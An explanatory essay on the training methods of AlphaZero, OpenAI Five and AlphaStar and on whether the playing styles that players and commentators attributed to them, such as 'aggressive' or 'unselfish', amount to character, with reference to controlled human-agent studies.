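# The Playing Styles of Self-Play Game Agents, and Whether They Amount to Character

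## What are self-play agents, and how were AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar trained?

A self-play agent is a computer program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached master level this way in the early 1990s. Three later agents made the approach famous. AlphaZero, which the London laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). OpenAI Five, from the American company OpenAI, beat the world champions of the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, reached the top league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II.

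Strong players who faced these agents or studied their games described them much as they would a human rival, using words such as dynamic, aggressive, unselfish and unorthodox. A playing style is a recognisable pattern in how a player chooses among reasonable moves. Whether such a style can be a kind of character depends partly on where it came from. The three agents are usually grouped together, but their styles have different origins, most notably because AlphaStar began by copying people.

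### The basic concepts

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. A small game can illustrate the parts of this process. Starting with four stones, two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

The system needs a policy, which is a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. Before training, the policy for four stones might be an even chance of taking one or two. In all three agents the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The system also receives a reward, a number given during or after play, which here is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

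In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Consider a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. While both sides still move at random, a player who takes one stone from four wins three games in four, and a player who takes two wins only half. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to take one. The opponent uses the same policy, so it improves too, and it soon learns to take both stones whenever two remain. From then on, taking two from four always loses, and the agent can learn this without being shown examples of good play.

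Most such systems also learn a value estimate, which predicts the result or total reward the agent will get from a situation. With four stones and random play, the player to move wins five games in eight, so the correct estimate is +0.25. With good play it rises to +1. With three stones, the player to move loses to a good opponent whichever move they make, so the correct estimate is −1. This is relevant to style because when two moves have the same expected result, a reward for the result gives the agent no reason to prefer either, so any regular preference must come from something else.

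Three further techniques distinguish the agents. Tree search looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. With four stones left, for example, a player can work out that taking one leaves the opponent in a losing position with three. Imitation learning trains a system to predict and copy people's moves in recorded games. If most people in the records took two stones from four, the system will also take two, and lose as they did. Reward shaping adds rewards for steps towards winning. A small bonus for each stone would give an untrained agent something to learn from before its first victory, but it would also favour taking two stones in a position where taking one wins.

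### The three games

Chess is the simplest of the three to describe. Two players alternate, and both see the whole board.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and gathers gold and experience to make that hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the other's central building. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so playing well requires guessing what the enemy is doing. The game runs in real time and lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions per game.

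Competitive StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies of many units in real time, with much of the opponent's activity hidden. No single strategy is best. An early attack may beat a player who puts economic growth ahead of defence, but lose to one who defends well. The defensive player may in turn lose to the one who focused on growth.

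### AlphaZero: the result and nothing else

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe one neural network with two outputs. It takes a board position *s* and returns **p**, a probability for every possible move, and *v*, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 to +1. So **p** is a policy and *v* is a value estimate. The parameters start at random, which makes the first games nonsense. Training then repeats a loop:

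1. The network plays both sides of a game. Before each move, a tree search runs 800 simulations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good value estimates so far, and that it has seldom tried. Some random noise at the root of the search gives unlikely moves a chance too.
2. The share of the search's visits that each move collects forms a new set of probabilities, **π**. The program draws its actual move from **π**.
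3. When the game ends, the rules give the score *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring *v* closer to *z* and **p** closer to **π**. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Step 4 works by reducing a single number, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalizes wrong predictions of the result. If the network rated a position at +0.6 and then lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. If it had rated the position at −0.8, the term would be only 0.04.

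The middle term compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search. Suppose the search gave 70 per cent of its visits to a move that the network had rated at 10 per cent. That move alone adds about 1.61 to the loss, but only about 0.25 if the network raises its rating to 70 per cent. In effect, the network learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better predictions and finds better moves.

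The last term penalises large parameters, a common precaution against fitting the training games too closely. In it, θ stands for all the network's parameters and *c* is a constant that sets the term's weight.

The formula takes no account of how a game is won. A quick attack and a slow squeeze both count as +1 if they win, and capturing a queen counts for nothing unless it changes the result. The way the search weighs moves can still influence style, though. DeepMind supplied the rules, an input format that matched the board, the typical number of legal moves (to scale the noise) and a maximum game length, after which a game counted as a draw. It supplied no human games, opening book or table of piece values. Training for chess took about nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated by 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

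Strictly speaking, AlphaZero is the name of a training method, not a player. Silver and colleagues used it to train a separate network for each game, so the chess player that people admired is one product of the method. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero's best-known matches were against Stockfish, the 2016 champion among conventional chess programs. In the first match, at one minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest. In a much longer test, reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the two programs played 1,000 games at three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the other 839. AlphaZero used its tree search during these matches, searching about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

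### OpenAI Five: self-play with a designed reward

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five as a single policy, a network of about 159 million parameters with a memory that carries over from one moment to the next. Five copies with identical parameters control the five heroes. Each copy receives nearly the same information, plus an input that marks which hero it controls, which lets the copies act differently. Descriptions of OpenAI Five's teamwork therefore concern one policy applied five times, not five separately trained players.

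OpenAI Five's latest policy played against itself in 80 per cent of its training games and against older versions in the other 20 per cent. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than the value estimate predicted, and limits how far one update can move the policy. The system usually learned from a batch of about two million frames of play every two seconds. During a game, it didn't use tree search; the policy drew an action from its current probabilities several times a second.

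A game of Dota 2 involves 20,000 decisions, far more than a game of Go, so a single win or loss at the end gives very little indication of which decisions mattered. OpenAI therefore used reward shaping, which also rewards or penalises events during the game. The policy received 5 for winning, and twenty further entries in the reward function covered other events. For example, each unit of gold gained added 0.006, and a hero's death subtracted 1. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks added 6, nominally more than winning, but every reward except the one for the result shrank by 40 per cent every ten minutes of the game. The algorithm also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that whatever helped one side hurt the other. Another setting, called "team spirit", controlled how far the five heroes shared their individual rewards.

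The designers wrote this list at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and changed it little afterwards. Berner and colleagues say it rewards things that human players generally agree are good. So although OpenAI Five never copied human games, human opinion about how to play Dota 2 still influenced it through the reward.

Human judgment also shaped OpenAI Five through hand-written scripts, which decided which items the heroes bought and kept ready for use, which abilities they improved, and how the courier carried goods. A separate program chose the heroes before each game. It used the network's predicted chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 possible line-ups to find the pick that would leave the opponent worst off even after its best reply. The system used data from human games only when it randomly varied the scripted purchases during training, drawing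 the substitutes from items that people usually buy for the same hero.

The version of OpenAI Five that played the world champions came from a single training run, which lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. During the run, the team made more than twenty major changes to the network, its inputs or the version of the game, and after each one they continued training the existing policy instead of starting again. OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning champions, by two games to none. Later that month it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against members of the public.

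### AlphaStar: imitation, then a league

AlphaStar first learned by imitating human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained a network for each race on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, to predict every action the human player took. They also gave the network a summary of the player's strategy, called *z*, which lists the first twenty buildings and units in order and what the player built or researched over the whole game. A second round of imitation used 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agent ranked above 84 per cent of human players.

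Reinforcement learning then started from this imitator. As with AlphaZero, the basic reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training also continued to use the human games in two ways. The main agents could earn extra rewards for following a strategy *z* drawn at random from the human records, and each kind of extra reward applied with a probability of one in four. All agents also received a penalty for moving their action probabilities away from the imitator's. Vinyals and colleagues call this use of human data critical to good performance.

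The opponents were unusual as well. Where strategies beat one another in a circle, an agent that trains only against its latest self can chase that circle without ever getting stronger overall. DeepMind's remedy was a league, a population of agents that trained against one another with different objectives. It had three kinds of member:

- Main agents, one for each race, trained against themselves and against past members of the league. These were the agents that DeepMind wanted to end up with.
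- Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and so exposed their particular weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all past members and looked for strategies that nobody in the league could answer.

At intervals the system froze a copy of each agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. It usually chose a main agent's past opponents according to how hard they were for that agent to beat. If the agent beat an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent's selection weight was (1 − *x*)ᵖ, where *p* is a positive constant. If *p* were 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would be chosen 25 times as often as one it beat nine times in ten. An opponent it always beat would not be chosen at all. Over 44 days the league produced almost 900 distinct players.

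During a match AlphaStar did no tree search. The network read the situation and issued its next action directly.

Two versions of AlphaStar played in public. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the earlier one beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. That version came from a 14-day league, played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and could observe every visible part of the map without having to move a camera as people do. DeepMind had also given some agents in the league aims beyond winning, such as building more of a particular unit. For the matches, it drew agents from the league's most effective mixture of strategies and did not reuse them. MaNa therefore faced more than one agent over his five games, so those games don't show a single player's style.

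Vinyals and colleagues describe the later version of AlphaStar, which played all three races, had to move a camera and worked under tighter speed limits. It played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service, where its ratings placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and in the Grandmaster league with every race. These games are better evidence of its general strength than the two showmatches, because it faced many opponents and they did not know they were playing AlphaStar.

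### The three compared

Only AlphaZero and OpenAI Five learned to play without copying people, and only AlphaZero was rewarded for the result alone.

| | AlphaZero (chess) | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar (later version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games used | None | None to train its choice of actions; item statistics from human games varied the scripted purchases | 971,000 games to imitate, then human strategies and a penalty for departing from the imitator |
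| Designer-chosen rewards | None beyond the result | Twenty, including gold, experience, deaths and buildings | Extra rewards for following strategies from human games |
| Search at play time | Yes, about 60,000 positions a second | None during the game; a search over line-ups when choosing heroes | None |
| Opponents in training | Its current self | Its current self (80%) and older versions (20%) | A league of almost 900 players, including exploiters |
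| Main match results | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish | 2–0 over OG | Above 99.8% of ranked players on Battle.net; the earlier version beat MaNa 5–0 |

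## How did players and commentators describe these agents, and how far can such impressions be trusted?

Players and journalists began describing AlphaZero's play within days of its first results in December 2017, and over the next two years they described OpenAI Five and AlphaStar in similar terms. Their descriptions fall into four kinds, each with a part that spectators can check against the games and a part about what produced the moves.

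| Kind of word | Examples | Visible in the games | Added by the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament | aggressive, dynamic | Early attacks, pieces given up for an attack | A taste for attacking |
| Strangeness | alien, unorthodox | Moves that some group of players would not make | A comparison, often with a group the speaker doesn't name |
| Will | purposeful, uncompromising, relentless | One plan kept up for many moves, safer options passed over | Determination |
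| Social attitude | unselfish, trusting | How a team divides its gold, which hero dies to save another | Concern for a teammate, or belief in one |

### Temperament

When DeepMind published its full results against Stockfish in December 2018, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov was openly pleased and said that AlphaZero "plays with a very dynamic style, much like my own". Silver and colleagues quoted him in their announcement, alongside Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who had analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games with Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master. Sadler described the style more precisely. He said AlphaZero kept its own pieces active, limited the moves available to its opponent's pieces, and gave up pawns and pieces early in a game for advantages that helped it only much later.

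In *Game Changer*, an interview for ChessBase India, Sadler described one of AlphaZero's recurring plans to Pai (2019). AlphaZero would push its edge pawn to h6, close to a black king on g8, trapping the king on the back row. It would then focus on opening lines towards the king, and it hardly mattered if Black had more pieces. Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, a column for *The Spectator*, called the style "aggressive, sacrificial" and gave a win over Stockfish that closely fits Sadler's account. By move 29 both of AlphaZero's rooks were deep in Black's half of the board, and the edge pawn reached h6 at move 42. Five moves later AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, which Keene says removed Black's only useful active piece. Black resigned at move 60.

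However, Regan told Pai that some of AlphaZero's openings were "quite quiet" and that some games followed current human opening theory. "Dynamic" describes how AlphaZero played after those openings better than it describes the openings themselves.

OpenAI Five's opponents described its much faster play in similar terms. In 2018 it played five strong players, most of them former professionals who had become commentators. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, one of the five, Fogged, explains that human teams approach an enemy and wonder whether they are the stronger side, whereas OpenAI Five "would just instantly start attacking". His teammate Merlini had not expected it to "dive" so much, which means chasing a hero into territory that the enemy's towers defend. When OpenAI Five beat the world champions OG in April 2019, The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2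 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* called it "aggressive from the get-go" because it had killed an enemy hero within the first ten seconds.

Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka, who played for OG in that match, gave a more careful description in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*. He found OpenAI Five "very aggressive at times", when it rated itself the stronger side. He said it took more risks when it was behind and became "very conservative" when it was winning. The word "aggressive" alone would lead a future opponent to expect attacks when OpenAI Five was winning, which is when JerAx saw caution.

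### Strangeness

The word "alien" comes from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and a strong chess player. He used it at a conference in California in the week that the first AlphaZero paper appeared, when DeepMind had released ten games. MIT Technology Review's *Alpha Zero's "Alien" Chess Shows the Power, and the Peculiarity, of AI* reports him saying that AlphaZero played neither like a human nor like a program but in "a third, almost alien, way". His examples were sacrifices of a bishop and a queen for a better position, and a queen that AlphaZero moved into the corner of the board. A year later Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, made a similar point about shogi. Silver and colleagues quote him as saying that AlphaZero's habit of moving its king to the centre of the board goes against shogi theory and looks dangerous to a person, yet AlphaZero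 stayed in control.

By contrast, Sadler, who had seen far more of the chess games, told DeepMind that AlphaZero played from its first move with a "very human sense of consistent purpose". In *Game Changer*, the book that grew out of their analysis, Sadler and Regan (2019) call AlphaZero's thought processes "more human-like" than those of traditional engines and write that much of its play matches the accepted human wisdom of the past 200 years.

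Part of this conflict disappears once commentators say what they are comparing the play with, and "alien" conveys very little until they do. Suppose AlphaZero gives up two pawns to confine the enemy king. The move looks human compared with the play of an older engine, which judges a position by adding up weighted features and gives heavy weight to the pieces on the board. It looks odd next to a modern professional's play because, as Sadler told Pai, players had learned from twenty years of strong engines that such attacks don't work. But it resembles the play of the attacking masters of the early twentieth century. Sadler compared reading the games to finding the lost notebooks of such a player, and he had his hero Alexander Alekhine in mind.

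Hassabis said AlphaZero played like neither a person nor a program, so some disagreement with Sadler remains. The two men were probably talking about different moves. Hassabis picked out a few startling ones from the first games, while Sadler described what he saw across thousands of games. Sadler's account is therefore better evidence of how AlphaZero ordinarily played.

Professional players also described AlphaStar's play as both humanlike and unorthodox. After losing to the earlier version in December 2018, MaNa told DeepMind that it had used "a very human style of gameplay", which he had not expected. TLO, who had also lost, said that it took well-known strategies and turned "them on their head". When DeepMind presented the later version in October 2019, a third professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, called AlphaStar "unorthodox", with strategies and a style "entirely its own". MaNa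 now said that it had developed its strategies differently from human players. His two remarks concern different versions of AlphaStar, so he may not have changed his mind.

Kelazhur attributed the "unimaginably unusual" play to the league in which AlphaStar's agents had competed with one another. That explanation leaves out AlphaStar's long reliance on human games. A system can evidently learn by copying people and still seem wholly original to a professional, so even an expert's impression of originality is poor evidence of where a style came from.

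Sadler and Regan's comparison of AlphaStar with AlphaZero has the same weakness. While watching AlphaStar's first broadcast, they heard a commentator remark that it moved units elsewhere as soon as those units stopped being useful. They make the same observation about AlphaZero's chess pieces in their book, and Sadler told Pai that AlphaStar's strategies were "remarkably similar to how it played chess". Neither of them plays StarCraft. The two programs shared no training data and used different methods, and any competent player moves idle units. Sadler and Regan had just spent a year on AlphaZero, so they were primed to see similarities to it.

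### Will

Sadler's phrase about consistent purpose is also a claim about will, as is his remark to Pai that AlphaZero "knows exactly the way it wants to play" and tries to play that way in all sorts of positions. JerAx said that OpenAI Five "wants to fight you" and that its pressure made it hard even to talk to his teammates. The phrase "no hesitation—no fear" is the PC Gamer journalist's summary of the human team's view, not a quotation from the players. "Uncompromising" and "relentless" also summarize remarks like these, but none of Sadler, Fogged, Merlini and JerAx used either word in these interviews.

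People readily attribute such states of mind to agents. In the second game of the 2018 match, a human player blocked an OpenAI Five hero's path with a ridge of rock, and the hero stood still until it died. The PC Gamer writer suggested that it was "perhaps confused" and yet aware of its coming death, though observers saw only that it had stopped moving.

Dotabuff, a Dota 2 statistics site, gave a clearer example in its analysis of the two games against OG. When a hero dies in Dota 2, it has to wait before returning unless its player pays gold to bring it back at once, which is called a buyback. According to the analyst, a person who buys back, teleports to safety and starts killing neutral monsters in the jungle for gold is usually on "tilt", a poker term for playing badly after losing one's temper. OpenAI Five bought back often and, as far as spectators could tell, for no good reason. From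 about the ninth level onwards, it did so instantly with most of its heroes. The analyst didn't see this as tilt, writing that the AI doesn't get "toxic or salty" and "just wants to win", and thought the policy was sound because it kept the team's lead in experience.

The reason this reading fails matters because the same mistake is possible with most of the words in the table. When a human player buys back, opponents infer temper from their experience of people. In an invented example, 100 players die in similar positions, and 20 of them have lost their temper. If 60 per cent of the angry players and 5 per cent of the calm ones buy back, 12 of the 16 buybacks come from angry players. An opponent who sees a buyback can then be 75 per cent sure that the player is on tilt, up from 20 per cent beforehand.

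Inferring anger from a buyback works only because calm players seldom buy back. If they did so as often as angry players, a buyback would leave the estimated chance that a player is angry at 20 per cent. OpenAI Five bought back routinely, so its buybacks could not show which inner state it was in, if it had any. The starting figure of 20 per cent does not apply to it either, because that figure is based on how often humans lose their tempers.

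As a report of a motive, the analyst's own conclusion, "It just wants to win", has little more support from the games than tilt does. It fits the buybacks, but it would also have fitted a refusal to buy back, as a way of saving gold for better items. The word "just" is also not quite right, because OpenAI's reward function included more than winning. The phrase may still help a human opponent predict what OpenAI Five will do, which is how the philosopher Daniel Dennett defends describing machines by beliefs and aims.

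### Social attitude

Human teams in Dota 2 usually give most of the gold to one or two "core" heroes, while the "support" heroes stay poor. OpenAI Five spread its gold and experience much more evenly, at least for the first fifteen or twenty minutes, and sent whichever hero was best placed to help in a fight. The Dotabuff analyst described this as a way to raise the chance of winning, but a reader commenting on the article wrote that "the AI isn't selfish".

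JerAx made the comparison with human motives more directly, though with some help from his interviewer. He told LiquidDota that when OpenAI Five divided the gold, "it feels like everyone does something for the team". He later said that most human professionals fail to put the team above themselves. The interviewer asked, "Just like OpenAI?" and JerAx agreed. He had noticed the teamwork himself, but the interviewer was the first to compare it with the selfishness of human players.

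Anyone can verify from the replays that the gold was distributed evenly. It is harder to say what selfishness would mean here, because one policy controlled all five heroes and the designers had set how far they shared their rewards. A human support player who hands over gold gives up something he might have kept, but it is not obvious that OpenAI Five's Viper gave up anything when another copy of the same policy became richer.

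The Dota 2 presenter Sheever gave the warmest description, after playing alongside copies of OpenAI Five in an exhibition OpenAI held on the day of the OG match. "My Viper gave his life for me," she said (quoted in OpenAI, 2019). She imagined the hero thinking that she must know what she was doing, and added, "he believed in me". She was partly joking, and remarked that human teammates don't often treat her that way.

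By Sheever's account, the Viper joined her in a bad position and died. OpenAI had trained the policy only in teams of its own copies, and says it was surprised by how easily the policy played alongside people. Nothing in that training required the policy to distinguish a trustworthy teammate from a careless one, so it may well have supported Sheever's hero exactly as it would have supported any hero in that place. Trust in the ordinary sense requires the ability to withhold it, and nothing in the episode indicates that the Viper had that ability.

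### Who was speaking, and which games they had seen

The laboratories published the remarks by Kasparov, Habu, TLO, MaNa, Kelazhur and Sheever, and some of Sadler's. A company choosing quotations for an announcement has reason to prefer admiring ones. DeepMind did keep MaNa's comment that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses, although it shortened his statement, but independent journalists recorded more faults. The PC Gamer article says that OpenAI Five placed its wards (devices for watching the map) in useless spots, dealt badly with invisible heroes, and lost a third game after the audience had chosen its heroes. JerAx explained how the AI's reputation affects the experience of playing against it. When it attacks, "you think 'it must know something that I don't'", and you only find out later that the attack wasn't always so clever.

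Impressions also depended on which games people saw. Before the December 2018 publication, DeepMind asked Sadler to pick twenty good games, and Habu chose ten of the shogi games. Yet most of AlphaZero's long games against Stockfish were draws. In Sadler and Regan's book, Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, says that more than 90 per cent of its games against itself end in draws at tournament speed. Anyone who knows AlphaZero only from the selected games will overestimate how often it wins by a brilliant attack. DeepMind did release 210 of the games against Stockfish, so readers could look further. Regan also credited the opponent, telling Pai that the games were exciting because a great attacker had met a great defender.

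Some of the witnesses were also close to the developers. Sadler and Regan already knew Hassabis and proposed the book to him. They worked from unpublished games, visited DeepMind's offices and had one of its researchers review the chess content. Hassabis wrote the introduction and Kasparov the foreword. This access made their account much more detailed than any other, and readers can check its specific claims about moves, but it is also a reason for caution about the adjectives they use. TLO was even closer to the developers. In October 2019 he said that AlphaStar "doesn't feel superhuman" and felt very fair to play against, but he had helped DeepMind set the limits on its speed, and he is listed as a member of the AlphaStar team.

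Some observers also recognised their own ideas in the agents. Kasparov saw his own style in AlphaZero, and Keene noted that Kasparov "must be gratified" when Sadler and Regan reached the same conclusion. JerAx said that he had long thought human teams distributed their gold badly, and that OpenAI Five had now convinced him. Such recognition has some value, because experts know their own ideas better than anyone and will spot them quickly. But when asked whose style comes closest to AlphaZero's, Sadler and Regan gave Pai five names: Kasparov, Viswanathan Anand, Judit Polgar, Mikhail Botvinnik and Magnus Carlsen. These players have clearly different styles, so the comparisons can't all be right as descriptions of an overall personality. They make sense one feature at a time, such as Polgar's way of building up an attack, Botvinnik's closed centres or Carlsen's willingness to give up material.

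The most specific descriptions are the most reliable. JerAx, who played the match, and the Dotabuff analyst, who watched the replays, both reported the even spread of gold. Readers can test Sadler's account of the edge pawn and the confined king on games he didn't choose. The words "alien", "dynamic" and "unselfish" are much vaguer, and some of the people who used them had reasons to be pleased with the agent.

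### What controlled studies found

Experiments can remove several of these problems. The following studies controlled which learned agent each ordinary participant met and recorded everyone's impressions, though none of them tested AlphaZero, OpenAI Five or AlphaStar.

Social psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on warmth (whether the stranger's aims are compatible with their own) and competence (whether the stranger can achieve those aims). In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske asked whether people judge game agents in the same way, and whether those judgments correspond to anything in how the agents were built.

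They used a small game called Coins, in which two players of different colours walk around a room and pick up coins of either colour. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take everything, about half of the coins add 1 point to the pair's total and the other half subtract 1, so the total stays near zero. Both players do well if each takes only coins of their own colour.

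All four agents learned through self-play, and they differed in two settings. The first, an angle θ, set the balance of rewards an agent aimed for. Selfish agents (θ = 0°) pursued only their own points, while prosocial agents (θ = 45°) aimed for equal rewards for both players. The second, ε, was the share of an agent's chosen actions that were replaced. One agent of each type played steadily, with no actions replaced (ε = 0), and the other was clumsy, with half replaced (ε = 0.5). During training, only the prosocial agents learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

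In the first experiment, 101 people each played twelve one-minute rounds, three with each agent, and earned ten cents a point. They rated each partner for warmth and competence and said which of two partners they preferred. They rated the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones and the steady agents more competent than the clumsy ones, and their ratings were fairly consistent from one round to the next. Ratings of warmth and competence together explained about 44 per cent of the variation in preferences, while participants' scores explained about 36 per cent. A second experiment, with 99 people and no negative payoffs, produced the same pattern.

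Stating a preference commits a person to nothing, so the third experiment gave its 301 participants a real choice. Each played one round with a single agent, rated it, and then decided whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. A one-unit rise in perceived warmth multiplied the odds of staying by 2.1. Perceived competence made no clear difference. In the first two experiments, people had slightly preferred the less competent partner, which McKee and colleagues had not expected and do not explain.

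These results are the best reason to take social descriptions of self-play agents seriously. After a minute of play, people who knew nothing about θ could detect a difference that the designers had built in. Their written comments went much further. Participants called the selfish agents "very hostile" and felt that one was "taunting" them, and one participant wanted to download an agent's code and erase it for being "hateful and mean". Some people felt guilty for having taken advantage of the prosocial agents.

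In the first experiment, a selfish agent cost its partner twenty cents for every wrongly coloured coin it took. At θ = 0° the partner's score had no weight, so the agent would have taken the same coins if nobody had lost money. Hatred would mean that it wanted the partner to lose. Participants were right about which agents took account of them, but they mistook indifference for malice. An opponent who feels that OpenAI Five "wants to fight you" could be making the same sort of error.

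DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents are closer to the three famous agents because they learned to play to win. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of thirty agents trained on a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agents saw only the screen's pixels and the game's points, and learned without human examples by playing with and against one another. Each developed its own internal rewards for events in the game, and a further round of selection adjusted these rewards towards winning.

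DeepMind then held a tournament that randomly mixed 40 human players with the agents as teammates and opponents. According to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, nobody was told which players were machines, and the teammates people said they preferred were mostly machines. DeepMind (2019) adds that participants rated the agents more collaborative than the human players in a survey.

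Concealing the machines' identity removes the effect of reputation that JerAx described, but not the effect of skill. A team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. The agents hit their targets 80 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for people, and by one measure reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds instead of 559. A teammate may seem collaborative simply because it keeps winning for the team. Changes during training strengthen this suspicion. Jaderberg and colleagues found that the agents learned to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag, which looks like loyalty, but dropped the habit about halfway through training, as defending the home base became more prominent. The finished agents that people praised as collaborative had largely given up one of their most companionable behaviours.

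An experiment with the card game Hanabi shows that skill alone can't explain how people rate a partner. The players work together to lay out cards in order, but each sees only the other's hand and must rely on a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, presented in 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned through reinforcement learning, using a method designed to help it cooperate with partners it had never played with. The participants did not know which program they were playing with, and the order varied.

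The researchers expected people to prefer the learned partner. Scores with the learned partner and with SmartBot did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including teamwork and trust. They found the learned partner "unpredictable, unreliable, and untrustworthy", according to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, even when the team had scored well. With 29 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. Many also rated themselves as experienced players, who may have firmer expectations of a partner than beginners do.

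A larger experiment has since shown that people do not dislike all learned agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports on 241 people who each played four Hanabi games with one program and four with another, without knowing which was which. They gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages an agent from reading hidden meanings into its partner's moves. They rated these agents above rule-based programs. Agents that played well with unfamiliar AI partners were not reliably popular with people.

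*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi experiment that includes the comparison missing from the 2021 study. Its 94 participants each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based program called Piers and two with a learned one called Rainbow. Piers's designers had derived it from human play, and Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers, so human play influenced Rainbow indirectly. Participants' ratings of Rainbow are therefore weak evidence of how people would rate an agent that had learned only from its own games.

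## What makes an agent trained to win look aggressive, patient or unselfish?

In the Coins experiments, one number in the reward largely determined whether people found an agent friendly or hostile. AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no number labelled "aggression", but each learned to maximise a precisely defined quantity, and small details of such a definition can change how an agent's play looks. It is hard to tell which detail produced which habit, because the developers usually measured how often their agents won but described their playing styles without measuring them.

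### Why AlphaZero gives up pieces

A player who gives up a rook for a knight is about two pawns worse off by the usual count. Silver and colleagues describe Stockfish's weighted features, which included a count of this kind along with mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The program would choose the sacrifice only if the other features made up for the two pawns, or if its search found a way to win the material back. So older engines did sacrifice, but they evaluated the resulting attack using features that programmers had thought of beforehand.

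AlphaZero learned to estimate the value of whole positions from the results of its training games, without a fixed value for each piece. If positions where it was down a rook but had trapped the enemy king often led to wins, its estimate for such positions rose. The network can also account for how features of a position interact, which a weighted sum of those features can't. For example, an enemy rook shut in behind its own pawns may count for almost nothing, and an attacker who has given up a rook is then hardly behind.

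An agent can look aggressive without having a taste for risk. AlphaZero's scale gives a certain draw a score of 0, the same as an even gamble between a win and a loss. A person who sacrifices a piece without being able to calculate the consequences accepts a risk, and can fairly be called bold. AlphaZero tends to play whichever move it estimates will score highest, whether that is a sacrifice or a dull move.

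AlphaZero's search may also favor sacrifices. In an invented example, White can sacrifice a knight, and Black has four plausible replies. The network scores the resulting positions at +0.3, +0.2, +0.2 and −0.3 for White, while White's quiet alternative scores +0.05 whatever Black does. Older engines used a worst-case search, which assumes that Black will find the best reply, so they would score the sacrifice at −0.3 and reject it. AlphaZero's search averages over the continuations it has explored. If it has explored the four replies equally, the sacrifice scores +0.1 and beats the quiet move.

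The average is correct if the −0.3 is a mistake and the true value is near +0.1, but it is too optimistic if Black really does have a refutation. Silver and colleagues point out that a neural network can make stray errors, which tend to cancel in an average, whereas a worst-case search carries the largest error up to the decision.

AlphaZero has some protection against this, because at Black's turn its search increasingly explores the moves that work well for Black. Once 90 per cent of the simulations go to the refutation and the rest are spread evenly, the average drops to about −0.25 and the sacrifice no longer looks good. Averaging therefore helps an attacker mainly while the search is still spread over several replies. The search should stay spread out longest when the network rates the one good defence as improbable.

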